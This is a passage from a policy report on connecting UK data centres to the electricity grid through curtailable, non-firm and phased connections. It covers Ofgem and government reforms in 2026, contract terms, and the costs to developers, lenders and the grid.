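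The partners also want a market for "compute-as-flexibility" that pays enough to attract many kinds of large electricity users. Data centers can already sell flexibility to NESO and local network companies if they meet the technical conditions, so the partners are mostly asking for better prices and easier access. They argue that the income would make computing cheaper and that the flexibility would reduce spending on networks and power stations. Other customers pay for these services through their bills, so whether they gain depends on the price.

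The last request is for dynamic tariffs, meaning transmission charges that change with grid conditions. These would give data centers that already have a connection a reason to shift their work. The partners argue that a site that moves its training runs to windy hours should pay less for energy, and they cite their ten-hour test. The five-minute carbon test is better evidence that a cluster could adjust its power use as the weather changes.

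A tariff also lets the data center decide whether to cut its power use. If a customer has an urgent deadline, the data center can pay the high price and keep running. That may be acceptable when the aim is to use more wind power, but a planner can't rely on a price signal alone to connect a larger site to a full substation.

### How curtailable connections work on local networks

Britain already has detailed rules for non-firm connections on local networks. Ofgem's *Access and Forward-Looking Charges Significant Code Review* (2022) changed how these networks charge for connections and define customers' rights to use the network. Ofgem's *Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement (DCUSA) DCP404* (2022) then approved standard terms for "curtailable connections", which took effect on 1 April 2023.

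Before that date, a customer received only an estimate of how much curtailment to expect. If actual curtailment was higher, the network company had no contractual obligation to pay, according to UK Power Networks' *Ofgem Significant Code Review (SCR)*. Each agreement now has a curtailment limit for every 12-month period. If the limit is 200 hours and the company curtails the customer for 230, it has to pay a published price for the extra 30 hours but nothing for the first 200.

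To set the limit, the network company starts with a year of demand on the equipment that needs reinforcement. It adds the customers who have accepted or received connection offers, then adjusts for the likelihood that some won't connect. It also applies a 95% threshold to allow for growth in other demand. Some respondents called the threshold arbitrary, but Ofgem accepted it and asked the industry to monitor how well the limits worked.

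The company must make reasonable efforts to stay within the limit, for example by buying flexibility from other customers. Ofgem wanted the price for exceeding the limit to be markedly higher than the price of that flexibility, so that curtailing customers beyond the limit would not be cheaper. SSEN, which runs local networks in Scotland and southern England, publishes separate prices for cuts in demand and cuts in generation.

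Most data centers would want a curtailable connection with an end date, after which UK Power Networks can no longer curtail them. The company sets the date according to how long reinforcing the network should take. It also offers connections with no end date to customers who don't want to contribute to the cost of reinforcement. Few data centers would save money by choosing one, because new demand customers normally pay nothing toward that cost unless the company considers the project speculative or the cost exceeds £1,720 per kilovolt-ampere, which is roughly £172 million for a 100 MW site.

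The curtailment limit doesn't count cuts that a local network company makes because of a shortage on the transmission network, or faults that cut off the customer's supply completely. UK Power Networks and National Grid Electricity Distribution treat transmission curtailment as a separate category in a joint consultation. The cuts that count could therefore stay within a data center's local limit while its total loss of power is much higher.

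The limit and the estimate also measure different things. At NGED, the limit is a number of hours based on the worst single constraint affecting the site, according to National Grid's *NGED Curtailment Estimator Guidance* (2026). The estimate is in megawatt-hours and covers all the constraints in the company's model, but it is not guaranteed. NGED curtails its newest customers first ("last in, first off").

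The cuts can be large. NGED's guidance includes a sample report for a wind and battery site that would lose 16.6% of its annual output. That site generates power, so the figure doesn't predict what a data center would face. But for a 100 MW data center that always ran at full power, losing the same share would be equivalent to running at 60 MW for about 3,600 hours, or more than 40% of the year. The site in the earlier illustration, which cut its power by an average of 20% for 200 hours, lost only about 0.5% of its annual energy.

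Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade body, wants network companies to publish how often and how severely they curtail customers. It argues that developers would then be more likely to accept non-firm terms, because they could include the expected curtailment in their investment case.

The curtailment limits also protect only customers connecting to the local network, while most of the demand queue is waiting for a transmission connection.

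### What a workable contract has to fix

A contract for the site with 60 MW of firm power could take many of its terms from the local rules. The numbers below are hypothetical but close to what the London cluster could do.

| Term | Possible wording for the 100 MW site |
|---|---|
| Depth | The operator can limit the site to 60 MW, but no lower |
| Hours | At most 200 hours in any 12 months, and at most 10 hours at a time |
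| Notice | A day for expected winter peaks, and two minutes after a fault |
| Measurement | The operator's own meter at the grid connection |
| Penalties | The site pays if it exceeds 60 MW, and the operator pays if it exceeds 200 hours |
| End date | All 100 MW becomes firm on 31 December 2033 |

The limit on hours needs the most care. If every hour of curtailment counts equally, an hour-long cut of 5 MW uses up as much of the operator's allowance as an hour-long cut of 40 MW. A limit in megawatt-hours would track the lost computing more closely, but it would allow many more hours of shallow cuts. The contract could include both limits.

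The contract also has to cover repairs that take longer than ten hours. The operator can't restore full power if that would overload the remaining transformers. One solution is to let the operator extend the cut but require it to pay for the extra hours, as local network companies do when they exceed their limits. The site could use the money to run generators or compensate its customers. The contract should also specify whether cuts caused by faults and transmission shortages count toward the 200 hours.

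The slowest immediate cut in London took 70 seconds, so two minutes' notice would leave some margin. A day's notice of a forecast peak would let the company reschedule jobs and warn its customers, which should make the cut cheaper.

A financial penalty may not be enough if the site ignores an instruction, because an overloaded transformer could fail and cut off everyone else. UK Power Networks monitors each curtailable site live and disconnects customers that don't comply, according to its *UKPN Constraint Breaches History*. A sudden disconnection would disrupt a data center far more than a controlled 40% cut, so the data center has a strong reason to respond on time.

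The end date gives the network owner a reason to finish the reinforcement. The local rules allow a company to move the date only in limited circumstances and with enough notice. HSF Kramer considers the level of curtailment and a time limit on it critical to whether investors will accept a non-firm connection. The contract should guarantee firm power by the end date, not just the completion of a particular upgrade. NGED warns that reinforcing one part of the network can reveal another bottleneck, in which case the data center could get its new transformer and still face curtailment.

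## What have the regulator, the government and the grid operators decided since the trial?

Since the trial, neither Ofgem nor the government appears to have made a rule that gives data centers an earlier connection date if they can cut their power on request. Developers can still try to negotiate a non-firm or phased connection. Ofgem has declined to make flexibility a test for a place in the queue. The government's conditions for priority help include support for flexibility, but it has not yet defined which sites can qualify.

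| Date in 2026 | Step | What it means for a flexible data center |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Ofgem calls for views on reforming demand connections | Ofgem asks what is holding back non-firm and phased connections |
| March | National Grid and its partners publish the London results | They propose faster connections, but can't grant them alone |
| March | The government consults on strategic demand | It asks what role flexible connections should play for large loads |
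| 13 April | Officials brief the AI Energy Council | They present three ways to use flexibility, all at an early stage |
| 16 June | Ofgem responds to the views it received | It rejects a flexibility test for the queue but keeps studying flexible terms |
| July | The government updates its clean flexibility roadmap | It points to an Ofgem update in the autumn |
| 29 July | Ofgem consults on a commitment fee and progress checks | Flexible sites would face them too |
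| 28 October | HM Treasury publishes the Data Centre Covenant | Strategic sites must support flexibility, among other things, to get help |

### Reforms that began before the results

Ofgem told the industry in November 2025, a month before the trial, that it planned a targeted response to the growth of the demand queue. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Call for Input* (2026) followed on 13 February, before the partners had published their results. Ofgem, the government and NESO had by then divided the work into three pillars:

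- **Curate** aims to keep projects that nobody is likely to build out of the queue.
- **Plan**, which the government leads, aims to give strategically important projects priority and to plan for the growth of data centers.
- **Connect** aims to connect more demand sooner while keeping the electricity system secure.

Flexibility comes mainly under Connect. A flexible data center would still have to pass the Curate checks, and under Plan, scarce capacity could go instead to a less flexible site that ministers considered more important.

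In March, National Grid used the London results to argue that the country could connect data centers without major new network capacity. Ofgem had already asked the industry about the practical obstacles to flexible connections.

The government published its consultation on strategic demand the same month. techUK's *DESNZ consults on cutting down electricity demand connection queue* (2026) describes two of its main proposals: a way to prioritize any strategically important demand project, and a separate process that would match data center connections to national plans. The government also asked about auctioning capacity and about flexible connections for large loads.

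Some organizations that wrote to Ofgem objected to auctions because the richest bidder might beat a project that was readier or more useful to the grid. A few wanted priority for projects with controllable demand. The government's consultation closed on 15 April, and in June Ofgem was still expecting the government to respond "in due course".

### Three mechanisms on the table in April

On 13 April, DESNZ officials presented three mechanisms to the AI Energy Council: curtailment during emergencies, non-firm connections with conditions set in advance, and voluntary services that would earn data centers extra income. They stressed that investors would need well-defined terms and acknowledged that the discussion was at an early stage.

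The Royal Academy of Engineering told the meeting that, according to International Energy Agency modeling, even 1% flexibility could make room for all the data centers the world is projected to add by 2035. Like the American headroom totals, that figure can't show how deep the cuts would have to be or whether a particular British substation has spare capacity.

Attendees also distinguished between switching a site off and gradually lowering its demand. They suggested using chip-level control and on-site batteries to lower demand without running diesel generators. The partners had tested chip-level control in London, and Alice Delahunty, the president of NGET, was at the meeting, but the minutes don't mention the trial.

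The council asked DESNZ to continue the technical work with a smaller group. This led to the Flex Technical Taskforce, which Ofgem planned to set up in late June. The taskforce has to work out how much flexibility the grid needs in order to connect more demand, and how much different data centers can provide.

### Ofgem's trilemma

In its June update, Ofgem described a "trilemma" between the needs of the electricity system, data center operators and investors. The system's needs vary with place, season and weather, and consumers ultimately bear the risk if supply falls short. The flexibility an operator can offer depends on its site and the kind of computing it sells. Investors need to know how much income the site could lose before they finance it.

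The earlier example of a 100 MW site with 60 MW of firm power shows how these needs conflict. If the contract allows 200 hours of curtailment a year, cutting 40 MW for all 200 hours would cost the site up to $24 million, at the earlier rate of about $3,000 of computing per megawatt-hour. A lender may dislike that figure but can plan for it.

The grid may still need the site to cut its power after the 200-hour limit is reached. Removing the limit would protect the grid, but the lender would have no maximum loss to plan for. Lowering it to 50 hours would reduce the largest loss to $6 million, but the grid operator would need another solution for the remaining hours. The operator might accept 200 hours of short evening cuts but not one 200-hour outage.

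A single national contract would therefore suit few sites. Ofgem wants the taskforce to match solutions to types of data center and to local network problems. It was also still gathering basic information about how flexibly each type can operate, and the London trial could supply that information for only a few kinds of computing.

### Why flexibility is not a test for joining the queue

Some respondents to the February call wanted the queue rules to favor projects that commit to flexibility, for example by proving that they could use batteries to help cut their demand. Ofgem declined to include this in the Curate measures (*Summary of Call for Input Responses*, 2026). It wants clear pass-or-fail checks that it can apply quickly and consistently across a long queue, without needing judgment. A flexibility test would need definitions, measurements and verification, which Ofgem expected to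 lead to inconsistent decisions and disputes.

As well as dropping flexibility, Ofgem decided against requiring planning consent or a committed customer before a project could get a confirmed place in the queue. It chose to check progress at later milestones instead.

Its objection to a flexibility test is convincing for a project that hasn't been built. Nobody can measure how quickly a data center will cut its power until its servers are installed, and the partners in London could test only a cluster that Nebius had already installed. A promise of flexibility also doesn't show whether a developer intends to build, because a speculative developer could promise a 40% cut as easily as a serious one.

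The objection is weaker for a developer that accepts a binding limit. A contract that limits a site to 60 MW at certain times is clear in advance, and a meter can later show whether the site complied. Ofgem could pass a developer that signs such a contract without judging the software behind it. It would still need a penalty large enough to deter developers from making promises they won't keep, and rules for deciding which limits are useful at which substations. Ofgem has left open the possibility of returning to the idea.

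### Why mandatory curtailment could let more sites connect

Ofgem is considering mandatory curtailment because it would let NESO plan less cautiously. Suppose NESO expects a group of new data centers to draw between 4 and 6 GW on a winter evening. Without control over them, it has to make sure it can supply 6 GW. If it could reliably order a 1 GW cut in an emergency, it could plan for 5 GW and leave the other 1 GW for new projects. In most years it might not have to order the cut.

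Existing customers and data centers would share the risk of this arrangement. Existing customers would be affected if the backstop failed, because NESO would have connected more demand than it could always supply, and data centers could have their supply interrupted. Ofgem acknowledged the industry's warnings about interruptions, but in June it had not decided whether the measure was necessary or feasible.

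The June update doesn't explain whether a data center that already offers flexibility would face fewer compulsory cuts than one that doesn't. If both faced the same cuts, data centers would have an incentive to let others pay for the software and batteries.

### The July proposals

The government's July update on its clean flexibility roadmap added little on data centers. New Project Media's *Ofgem readies update on demand connections reform* reports that DESNZ called demand connections reform "critical" for giving flexible demand timely access to the grid and referred to the measures Ofgem was due to describe in the autumn.

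Ofgem's consultation of 29 July was more concrete, but it was about the connection queue. Ofgem proposed a commitment fee for data centers above 40 MW, worth 2.5% to 7.5% of the average cost of building one. That is about £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt requested, or £24 million to £71 million for a 100 MW site. A developer would have to provide financial security for the whole fee from the day it accepted a connection offer until the site was connected, and would lose the money if it abandoned the project.

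The developer would also have to show evidence of progress at set milestones. The evidence would include a credible customer for the computing, orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times, and enough money and technical ability to finish the project. Companies that plan to run their own data centers would have different milestones from those that plan to lease or sell them. A project that failed to meet a milestone could lose its place.

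These measures could help a flexible data center if they removed speculative projects ahead of it. But the fee could also put flexible sites at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of a substation with 40 MW of headroom, the fee would not apply to the 40 MW site with no flexibility, while the developer of the 67 MW flexible site would have to provide £16 million to £48 million in security. Charging less for non-firm megawatts would reduce that difference.

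The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem planned to make its decisions later in 2026. Before the deadline, NGED said in National Grid's *Latest Ofgem Consultation launches, July 2026* (2026) that it would respond and urged data center developers and operators to do the same.

### Priority for strategic data centers

The government's largest intervention was the Data Centre Covenant, which HM Treasury issued with the October budget. The Treasury encourages every data center to meet the covenant's tests, and "strategic" ones must meet them to get extra government help. As part of the test on electricity bills, data centers should support "an efficient, flexible, and resilient energy system". Strategic sites should also report each year on their participation in flexibility services.

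This is the closest the government has come to rewarding flexibility with faster access to the grid. But the test doesn't specify how large, fast or long the cuts must be, so a strategic site might pass with a small paid service that did nothing for its local substation. A very flexible site would still get no priority if ministers didn't consider it strategic. The government has yet to publish the definition.

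Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) lists four kinds of grid help for sites that qualify. The government would:

- reserve and reallocate grid connections, including capacity that other projects give up;
- work with NESO and the network companies to find places with spare capacity before 2030;
- help strategic data centers take over connection contracts that other data centers hold for dates before 2030;
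- allow a few exceptionally strategic sites to generate their own power temporarily, if nothing else could supply them in time.

Most of this help would change who gets the available capacity, whereas flexibility could let more sites share it. The two approaches could be combined. For example, the government could transfer a contract for 60 MW of firm power to a strategic site, and the network owner could add 40 MW on non-firm terms.

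The option to generate power on site responds to existing demand from developers. Ofgem counted about 117 active enquiries and applications to connect to the gas networks, and believes most of the recent growth comes from data centers hoping to open before their electricity grid connection is ready.

Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, reported that the government described the covenant as an offer of "faster and more certain delivery" in return for responsible development. Delivery depends on more than a grid connection, and Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, pointed out that projects were also getting stuck in the planning system. On budget day, the government published a separate draft planning policy for data centers in England, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for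 Data Centres* (2026). It is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Letting developers build their own connections

Ofgem has made firmer plans for construction than for flexibility. It has decided to use the new powers over industry codes to let more developers build high-voltage equipment and then hand it to the network company. Developers can currently do this only in limited cases, such as when the site is within 2 km of the transmission network and nobody else is likely to share the equipment. Ofgem is also developing a license for independent companies that want to own such equipment permanently.

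In Ireland, where most customers build their own connections, some projects finished 11 months sooner and cost about 20% less. The British government cited the same 11-month saving on 29 September, when it promised more self-build connections and announced a public body to invest in the network. Its announcement, DESNZ's *Great British Grid to speed up connections and cut bills* (2026), contains no measures on flexible demand.

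Self-build could still make flexibility more useful. In the earlier example, where the substation would be ready in 2029 and the wider reinforcement in 2033, finishing the substation 11 months early would let a flexible site open that much sooner. A site that needed a firm connection would have to wait until 2033 regardless.

NESO and NGET have begun to prepare for this. Developers that want to own their equipment usually need to connect at high voltage and run their own substation. Scottish customers can already get such offers. In England and Wales, NESO has asked some demand customers in the reformed queue whether they would want one.

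### What became of the autumn promises?

Ofgem's June update included four steps for the autumn and winter that matter to flexible data centers.

| Step | When Ofgem expected it | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update on the connection agreements available | Autumn 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Consultation on operational control measures | Autumn 2026, if required | Apparently not open |
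| Flex Technical Taskforce's report to the AI Energy Council | Autumn 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Next window for connection applications | Last quarter of 2026 | Unconfirmed, and a delay looks likely |

Ofgem planned to use the missing consultation to confirm whether it needed mandatory curtailment, how to impose it and what the effects would be. Until Ofgem confirms this, even a company that signs a firm connection agreement can't rule out being forcibly curtailed later.

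The application window probably depends on the queue reform, which is now due to run into early 2027. NESO and the network companies would struggle to assess a new round of applications without knowing how much capacity existing projects will take.

Neither the agreements update nor the report would give flexible sites a new right to connect sooner, even if Ofgem and the taskforce kept to their schedule. Ofgem intended the update mainly to explain existing terms. The taskforce was to identify obstacles and possible reforms, and Ofgem would then develop any rule changes and consult on them. That makes a new rule before 2027 unlikely. Ofgem had hoped to clarify at least the direction of its policy before the window opened, so that developers would know what they were applying for.

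### Have officials used the London results?

Ofgem's June update doesn't mention the London trial, and neither do the council's minutes or the energy test in the covenant. The dates also make it hard to credit the trial with the main reforms. Ofgem announced its response to the queue before the trial took place, and a working group on the Connect pillar was already meeting in January 2026, two months before the results came out.

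The taskforce is a more plausible case, since the council called for further work on flexibility at a meeting about a month after National Grid announced the results. But several large data center companies also attended, and the minutes don't attribute the idea to anyone. The most direct official support for the trial's conclusions is Ofgem's funding for Project FLARE, the partners' follow-up study. The funding is for more research and doesn't commit Ofgem to changing the connection rules.

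NESO's role has mostly been technical. It leads the analysis of what the electricity system needs from large users and runs an expert group that is working out the technical requirements for connecting them. In April it said that 6 GW of data centers would be manageable, but it was referring to the size of the load. The minutes record no view from NESO on whether software like Conductor could justify a faster connection.

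The other network companies disagree most clearly over who should build high-voltage equipment. Thirteen transmission and local network companies answered Ofgem's February call, and one of the transmission companies strongly opposed letting developers build this equipment and transfer it.

MPs were due to question National Grid, NESO and Ofgem together on 7 December 2026 about data centers' energy demands, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). National Grid's witness was Steve Smith, who had presented the London results for the company in March.

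## Would data center companies and their lenders accept the terms?

Many data center developers would accept some cuts to their power in return for an earlier connection, as long as they can choose the terms and know the most they could lose. On plausible figures, 200 hours of partial cuts a year would cost a company far less than waiting for a firm connection. The main objections are to unlimited cuts and to terms that would make sites rely on diesel generators.

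### What developers told Ofgem

Ofgem received 120 responses to its February call for views and counted how many supported each kind of flexible terms.

| Terms | For | Against | No view | Data center developers in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-led flexibility agreement | 61 | 5 | 54 | 19 |
| Non-firm connection | 43 | 11 | 66 | 17 |
| Phased connection | 59 | 3 | 58 | 24 |

Under a demand-led flexibility agreement, a customer adjusts its demand to help the grid. Ofgem noticed that respondents used terms like "flexible" and "non-firm" inconsistently, so the first two rows probably overlap.

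Non-firm connections had the least support and the most opposition. At least 29 data center developers must have responded, because that many supported a separate proposal to let developers build and own high-voltage equipment. So at most 17 in 29, or about 59%, supported non-firm connections, compared with at most 83% for phased connections. Developers give up less with a phased connection, because it normally involves no cuts.

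Respondents were answering a regulator's question, so the counts don't measure opinion of the London trial. The partners published the trial's results on 3 March 2026, ten days before responses closed (Electrical Review, *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand*, 2026). The sample also leans toward companies that want connections. Of the 120 respondents, 57 were developers of demand projects, including 18 that also develop generation, and only three were investors.

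Supporters wanted flexibility to be voluntary, with developers deciding whether it suited their business. They also wanted a clear reward, and a few warned that money alone might not make up for the cost of redesigning a site's operations. An earlier connection might make the redesign worthwhile, as developers have told Ofgem they may be willing to design flexibility into a new data center if it gets them connected sooner.

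### Is a cut cheaper than a delay?

The earlier example of a 100 MW site with 60 MW of firm and 40 MW of non-firm power gives a rough answer. Suppose the reinforcement for the last 40 MW will take four more years. The company can leave that 40 MW unused until then, or use it now and accept up to 200 hours of cuts a year.

Assume that:

- computing earns about $3,000 per megawatt-hour, as in the simulation by Ji and colleagues;
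- customers rent every chip all year;
- the site can never catch up on work it loses;
- all 40 MW runs computers, with nothing set aside for cooling.

The non-firm 40 MW would then earn about $1.05 billion in a year without cuts. The maximum loss of $24 million from 200 hours of cuts is 2.3% of that. Over four years, the company would lose up to $96 million to cuts, compared with $4.2 billion by waiting.

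The 2.3% doesn't depend on the price of computing, because a lower price would reduce both sums by the same proportion. A year of the heaviest permitted cuts loses the same revenue as opening the 40 MW about eight days late.

Revenue overstates the cost of waiting, though, because a company that hasn't opened hasn't paid for chips, staff or electricity. If we also assume that profit is 10% of revenue, each year of waiting costs $105 million. The cuts still cost close to the full $24 million, because most of the site's costs continue while its chips are idle. Accepting the cuts would therefore leave the company with a profit of about $81 million a year, compared with nothing while it waits.

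A data center landlord doesn't earn the $3,000, but it has to pay for its building. At Ofgem's average cost of £9.5 million per megawatt, a 100 MW site would cost £950 million. If the landlord finished the building before it had any power and financed it at 8%, waiting would cost £76 million a year. Few landlords would knowingly build that early, so this is a high estimate.

In a November study, 70% of data center operators said grid access was limiting their expansion, according to BusinessGreen's *70 per cent of data centre operators claim grid access limiting expansion* (2026).

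The other rewards for flexibility are less persuasive. NESO's *Call to Industry* invites data centers and other large users to earn extra income by adjusting their demand. A buyer would have to pay about £2,250 per megawatt-hour to make up for $3,000 of lost computing per megawatt-hour, assuming an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. A lower price could still be enough for computing that can be delayed, since the company would earn most of the revenue from it later.

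Lower network charges are an even weaker incentive for any one company, because every customer would share any saving, including data centers that never cut their power. National Grid's Steve Smith said that the approach tested in London would "help to lower network charges for customers over time", as quoted in Data Centre Review's *Flexibility trial could see data centres given faster grid connections*. The dynamic tariffs that the trial partners want would reward the flexible site itself, but they are still a proposal.

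### Why lenders want a limit

A few respondents told Ofgem that lenders and investors need to be highly certain of a large data center's revenue, and that open-ended curtailment would undermine investment decisions. This is mostly a secondhand account of what lenders think. In August, a NatWest representative attended a forum on energy demand held by the renewable energy trade body REA (2026), but the minutes record no comment from the bank.

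The concern makes sense because if a site opens four years early, the owner keeps the extra profit, while the lender receives only the agreed repayments. If cuts to its power reduce the site's income too far, the lender may not be repaid in full, so the lender has to look at the worst year the contract allows.

In the example, cuts up to the 200-hour limit would reduce the annual profit on the non-firm 40 MW from $105 million to $81 million. About 876 hours of cuts, or 10% of the year, would eliminate the profit. The wind and battery site in National Grid's sample report loses 16.6% of its output. If cuts took the same share of the year's computing on the 40 MW, the company would lose about $69 million a year on that capacity. A lender can't rule out such a loss if the contract doesn't limit the cuts.

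Respondents asked for the terms that would let a lender calculate this risk: a maximum level of curtailment, a method for measuring it, a notice period, rules on compensation and a clear path to a firm connection. Some of their caution comes from experience with earlier agreements on local networks. Ofgem notes concerns about these agreements, in which network companies offered very high levels of curtailment. Newer local agreements limit the hours of curtailment, but transmission customers have no such limit.

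Phased connections carry a different financial risk, because a developer may order servers and arrange loans for a second phase that the network company then delivers late. Respondents wanted standard terms for what triggers each increase in power, and some doubted that network companies had enough staff to deliver every phase on time. Respondents also admitted that developers find it hard to forecast their growth in detail so far ahead.

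NGET's Niki Kesharaju described the wider problem to the REA forum as a "circular dependency". Customers want certainty about power before they invest, while network companies want committed customers before they build. A non-firm contract with a fixed limit and an end date could help with both by giving the lender a defined worst case and the network company a paying customer.

### Service contracts and critical work

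Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the colocation company Equinix sent representatives to the April meeting of the AI Energy Council. The minutes do not attribute views to particular companies. Attendees were open in principle to voluntary flexibility and widely preferred it to compulsion, but they raised several practical objections.

The most immediate problem was that cloud companies promise their customers constant service. A contract guaranteeing 99.9% availability, for example, would allow less than nine hours of downtime a year. A site that shut down for 200 hours would far exceed that limit.

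In a partial cut, however, a site limited to 60 MW can keep its urgent services running and slow everything else. It would break its promises only if the urgent work needed more than 60 MW. Cloud companies already sell cheaper computing that they can withdraw at short notice, so they could move more of the flexible work onto those terms. The Royal Academy of Engineering asked the council how feasible it would be to change service contracts, but the minutes don't record an answer.

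This is harder for colocation landlords, which typically promise their tenants a supply of electricity. Limiting a tenant's power could break that promise even if the tenant's computers stayed on. Landlords would also have to agree to the cuts before they knew who their tenants were or what they would run. Members of the REA forum said that colocation developers apply for connections three to five years before they need power, without signed customers.

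The companies also worried about critical national work. The government made data centers part of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). But a single building can hold both a hospital's records and a retailer's sales forecasts, and attendees said critical workloads were difficult to distinguish from the rest.

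A company could avoid having to identify which jobs need protection by protecting every job unless the customer agreed to let it slow down. But fewer jobs would then provide the cut in power, so each would have to slow down more. A company that trains its own AI models has much less trouble identifying the jobs to protect, because it knows what it is running.

### Batteries, generators and the diesel problem

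When software can't provide the whole cut, on-site equipment has to supply the rest. The amount needed varies enormously with the terms.

In the earlier example of a site with 60 MW of firm power, the computers draw 83 MW and cooling and other equipment draws 17 MW. If the computers cut their power by 40%, as in London, the site saves about 33 MW at once but is 7 MW short of the required 40 MW until the cooling slows down too. If that takes half an hour, a battery covering the 7 MW gap would supply less than 4 megawatt-hours (MWh), a small amount for a site this size.

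To avoid any slowdown during a four-hour evening cut, the company would need a much larger battery, with 160 MWh of usable storage. If all 200 hours of cuts came in four-hour blocks, the battery could prevent the loss of up to $24 million of computing a year, or $96 million over the four years before the connection became firm. It would pay for itself in that time if it cost less than about $600 per kilowatt-hour of storage, before interest and charging losses. Large grid batteries generally cost less than that, and the company could keep using the battery after the four years.

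The battery would also have to recharge between cuts. A site drawing its full 100 MW would have no spare connection capacity for this, so it would have to slow some computing overnight or run below its limit. Attendees at the REA forum also heard that on-site generation and storage face shortages of equipment and land.

Solar panels were another of the council's suggestions for reducing grid demand without diesel. They would do little on a winter evening after dark.

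Diesel becomes attractive in a long outage. Covering 40 MW for the five-day repair in the earlier example would take 4,800 MWh, or 30 times the energy in the 160 MWh battery. Diesel generators using 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour would burn about 1.3 million liters. Even at £2 a liter, the fuel would cost £2.6 million, compared with up to $14 million (about £11 million) in lost computing. A company that already owned generators would have a strong reason to run them unless its contract or permit prevented it.

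At 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide per liter, the fuel burned over those five days would emit about 3,500 tonnes. That is nearly twice the 18-month emissions of a 1,000 kVA construction generator, based on the figure the consultancy Project Infinity Solutions gave the REA forum.

Attendees at the council meeting warned that non-firm connections could increase reliance on diesel and cause environmental and permitting problems. This has already happened in the United States, where the grid operator PJM asked data centers and other large customers to switch to their own power during two heatwaves in July 2026. *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis* (Alexander, 2026) reports that generators ran for 1,799 hours beyond the limits in their environmental permits. The US energy secretary had authorized this, and nearby residents saw black smoke from the generators. Alexander warns that Britain could face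 the same problems if it writes demand flexibility into connection agreements.

Data Centre Review's *Why data centres must be included in the UK's clean flexibility strategy* (2026) calls the idea that flexibility relies on diesel "a misconception that must be retired". The London trial supports that view for partial cuts of a few hours, but not for a fully non-firm connection, under which a site may have to draw no power from the grid. The network operator could avoid much of the diesel use by limiting how deep and how long the cuts are, and the contract could also restrict which generators count.

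Gas engines are another option. Clarke Energy, which supplies on-site power plants, proposed to the REA forum that data centers start with engines or turbines, add batteries and renewables, and later switch to low-carbon fuels. But the later steps may never happen. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the government's Data Centre Covenant, which allows some on-site generation before a grid connection is ready, "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). However, strategic sites should report their emissions every year under the covenant, according to HM Treasury.

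A data center could also pay other people to cut their demand, so that its own computers can run without interruption. Axle Energy wants data centers to fund this kind of flexibility from nearby electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. It told the REA forum that this could bring connections forward by at least four years, depending on the location. If each home reduced its demand by 1 kW, a 40 MW cut would take 40,000 homes, all served by the same overloaded equipment. Axle would profit from the scheme, and the forum's minutes give no example of a data center that has connected this way.

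### Would companies build abroad instead?

Several attendees at the council meeting warned that badly designed incentives could push computing and investment abroad. The earlier calculation compared a non-firm connection in Britain with no connection at all, but a company that could get firm power equally quickly in another country would save the $24 million a year by going there.

But curtailment is only one of the costs it would compare. Powering a data center in the UK costs four times as much as in the United States, and more than in other European markets, according to Social Market Foundation research cited by Clark and colleagues. Companies that still choose Britain must have other reasons, and officials told the council that some computing has to stay in the country for security or to keep response times short. AI training is better suited to flexible operation than a service that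 needs to be near its users, but it is also easier to move, so the companies best able to accept the terms may also find it easiest to leave.

AI Growth Zones are areas the UK government has chosen for very large data centers. The government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* promises to bring power to these sites up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW site up to £80 million a year on electricity. At the same rate, a 100 MW site would save up to £16 million a year. A discount of that size would nearly cover the maximum loss from 200 hours of cuts, which is about £18 million.

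Some attendees also worried that the government might use flexibility as a substitute for investing in power stations that can run whenever needed. A company that agreed to four years of cuts could find the country still short of power when the four years ended. An end date in the contract would protect the company only if the operator had to pay for missing it.

### Reactions to the London results

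Most public reactions to the trial have come from the partners, the trade press and trade bodies. Enlit World asked whether AI could help moderate the surge in demand it was causing, and answered "yes, partially at least". In *Blowing Off Steam*, NVIDIA, one of the partners, makes the fairly modest claim that proven flexibility could support faster conversations with utilities about connections.

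The REA is more enthusiastic. Its guide to data center flexibility quotes Steve Smith and cites the trial as evidence that flexible sites could connect sooner and help reduce network charges. The REA wants Ofgem and NESO to offer faster, cheaper connections to sites that commit to cutting their demand. It also wants planning authorities to make developers demonstrate flexibility before they build, which conflicts with the voluntary approach most companies prefer.

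techUK has been more cautious. Before the results came out, techUK said that flexible agreements must reflect the "operational realities of data centres" and how long they take to develop. It has a strong interest in finding a solution, since techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026) describes the queue as "arguably the most significant barrier" its sector faces.

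AI cloud companies are among those with the most to gain. But neither Nebius nor Nscale, whose long wait for power Cawley described, appears to have said publicly that it would accept a non-firm connection for a whole site. Researchers at Imperial College London's workshop thought it was still unclear how to motivate data center owners to be flexible.

National Grid has started discussing the software with customers. At the REA forum in August, Kesharaju listed "flexibility-backed solutions" among the connection options NGET is deploying and gave Emerald AI as an example of a platform on trial. Kesharaju also said regulators would need to accept the risks of non-firm and phased connections. No data center company appears to have signed a British connection agreement that depends on Emerald AI's software.

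## Have flexible terms brought earlier connections in other countries?

The closest case is in Hillsboro, Oregon, where a 72 MW data center received its first power in 2025 and is expected to reach full power years early with the help of a battery. The local utility will control the battery, so the data center won't have to slow its computers. Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly rules, approvals and contracts for batteries.

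| Place | What the customer accepts | Limit on hours | Strongest evidence of an earlier connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro, Oregon | The utility controls a battery at the site | Not published | A 72 MW data center with part of its power |
| Central United States | Cuts when the grid is full or in an emergency | None reported | A service approved in June 2026 |
| Texas | Unpaid disconnection within 30 minutes | None reported | Approval for a proposed 260 MW data center |
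| Netherlands | Partial or full cuts at busy times | 15% of the year | Contracts for two large batteries |
| Ireland | A duty to supply power to the grid | Not applicable | A policy adopted in December 2025 |

### A battery in Oregon

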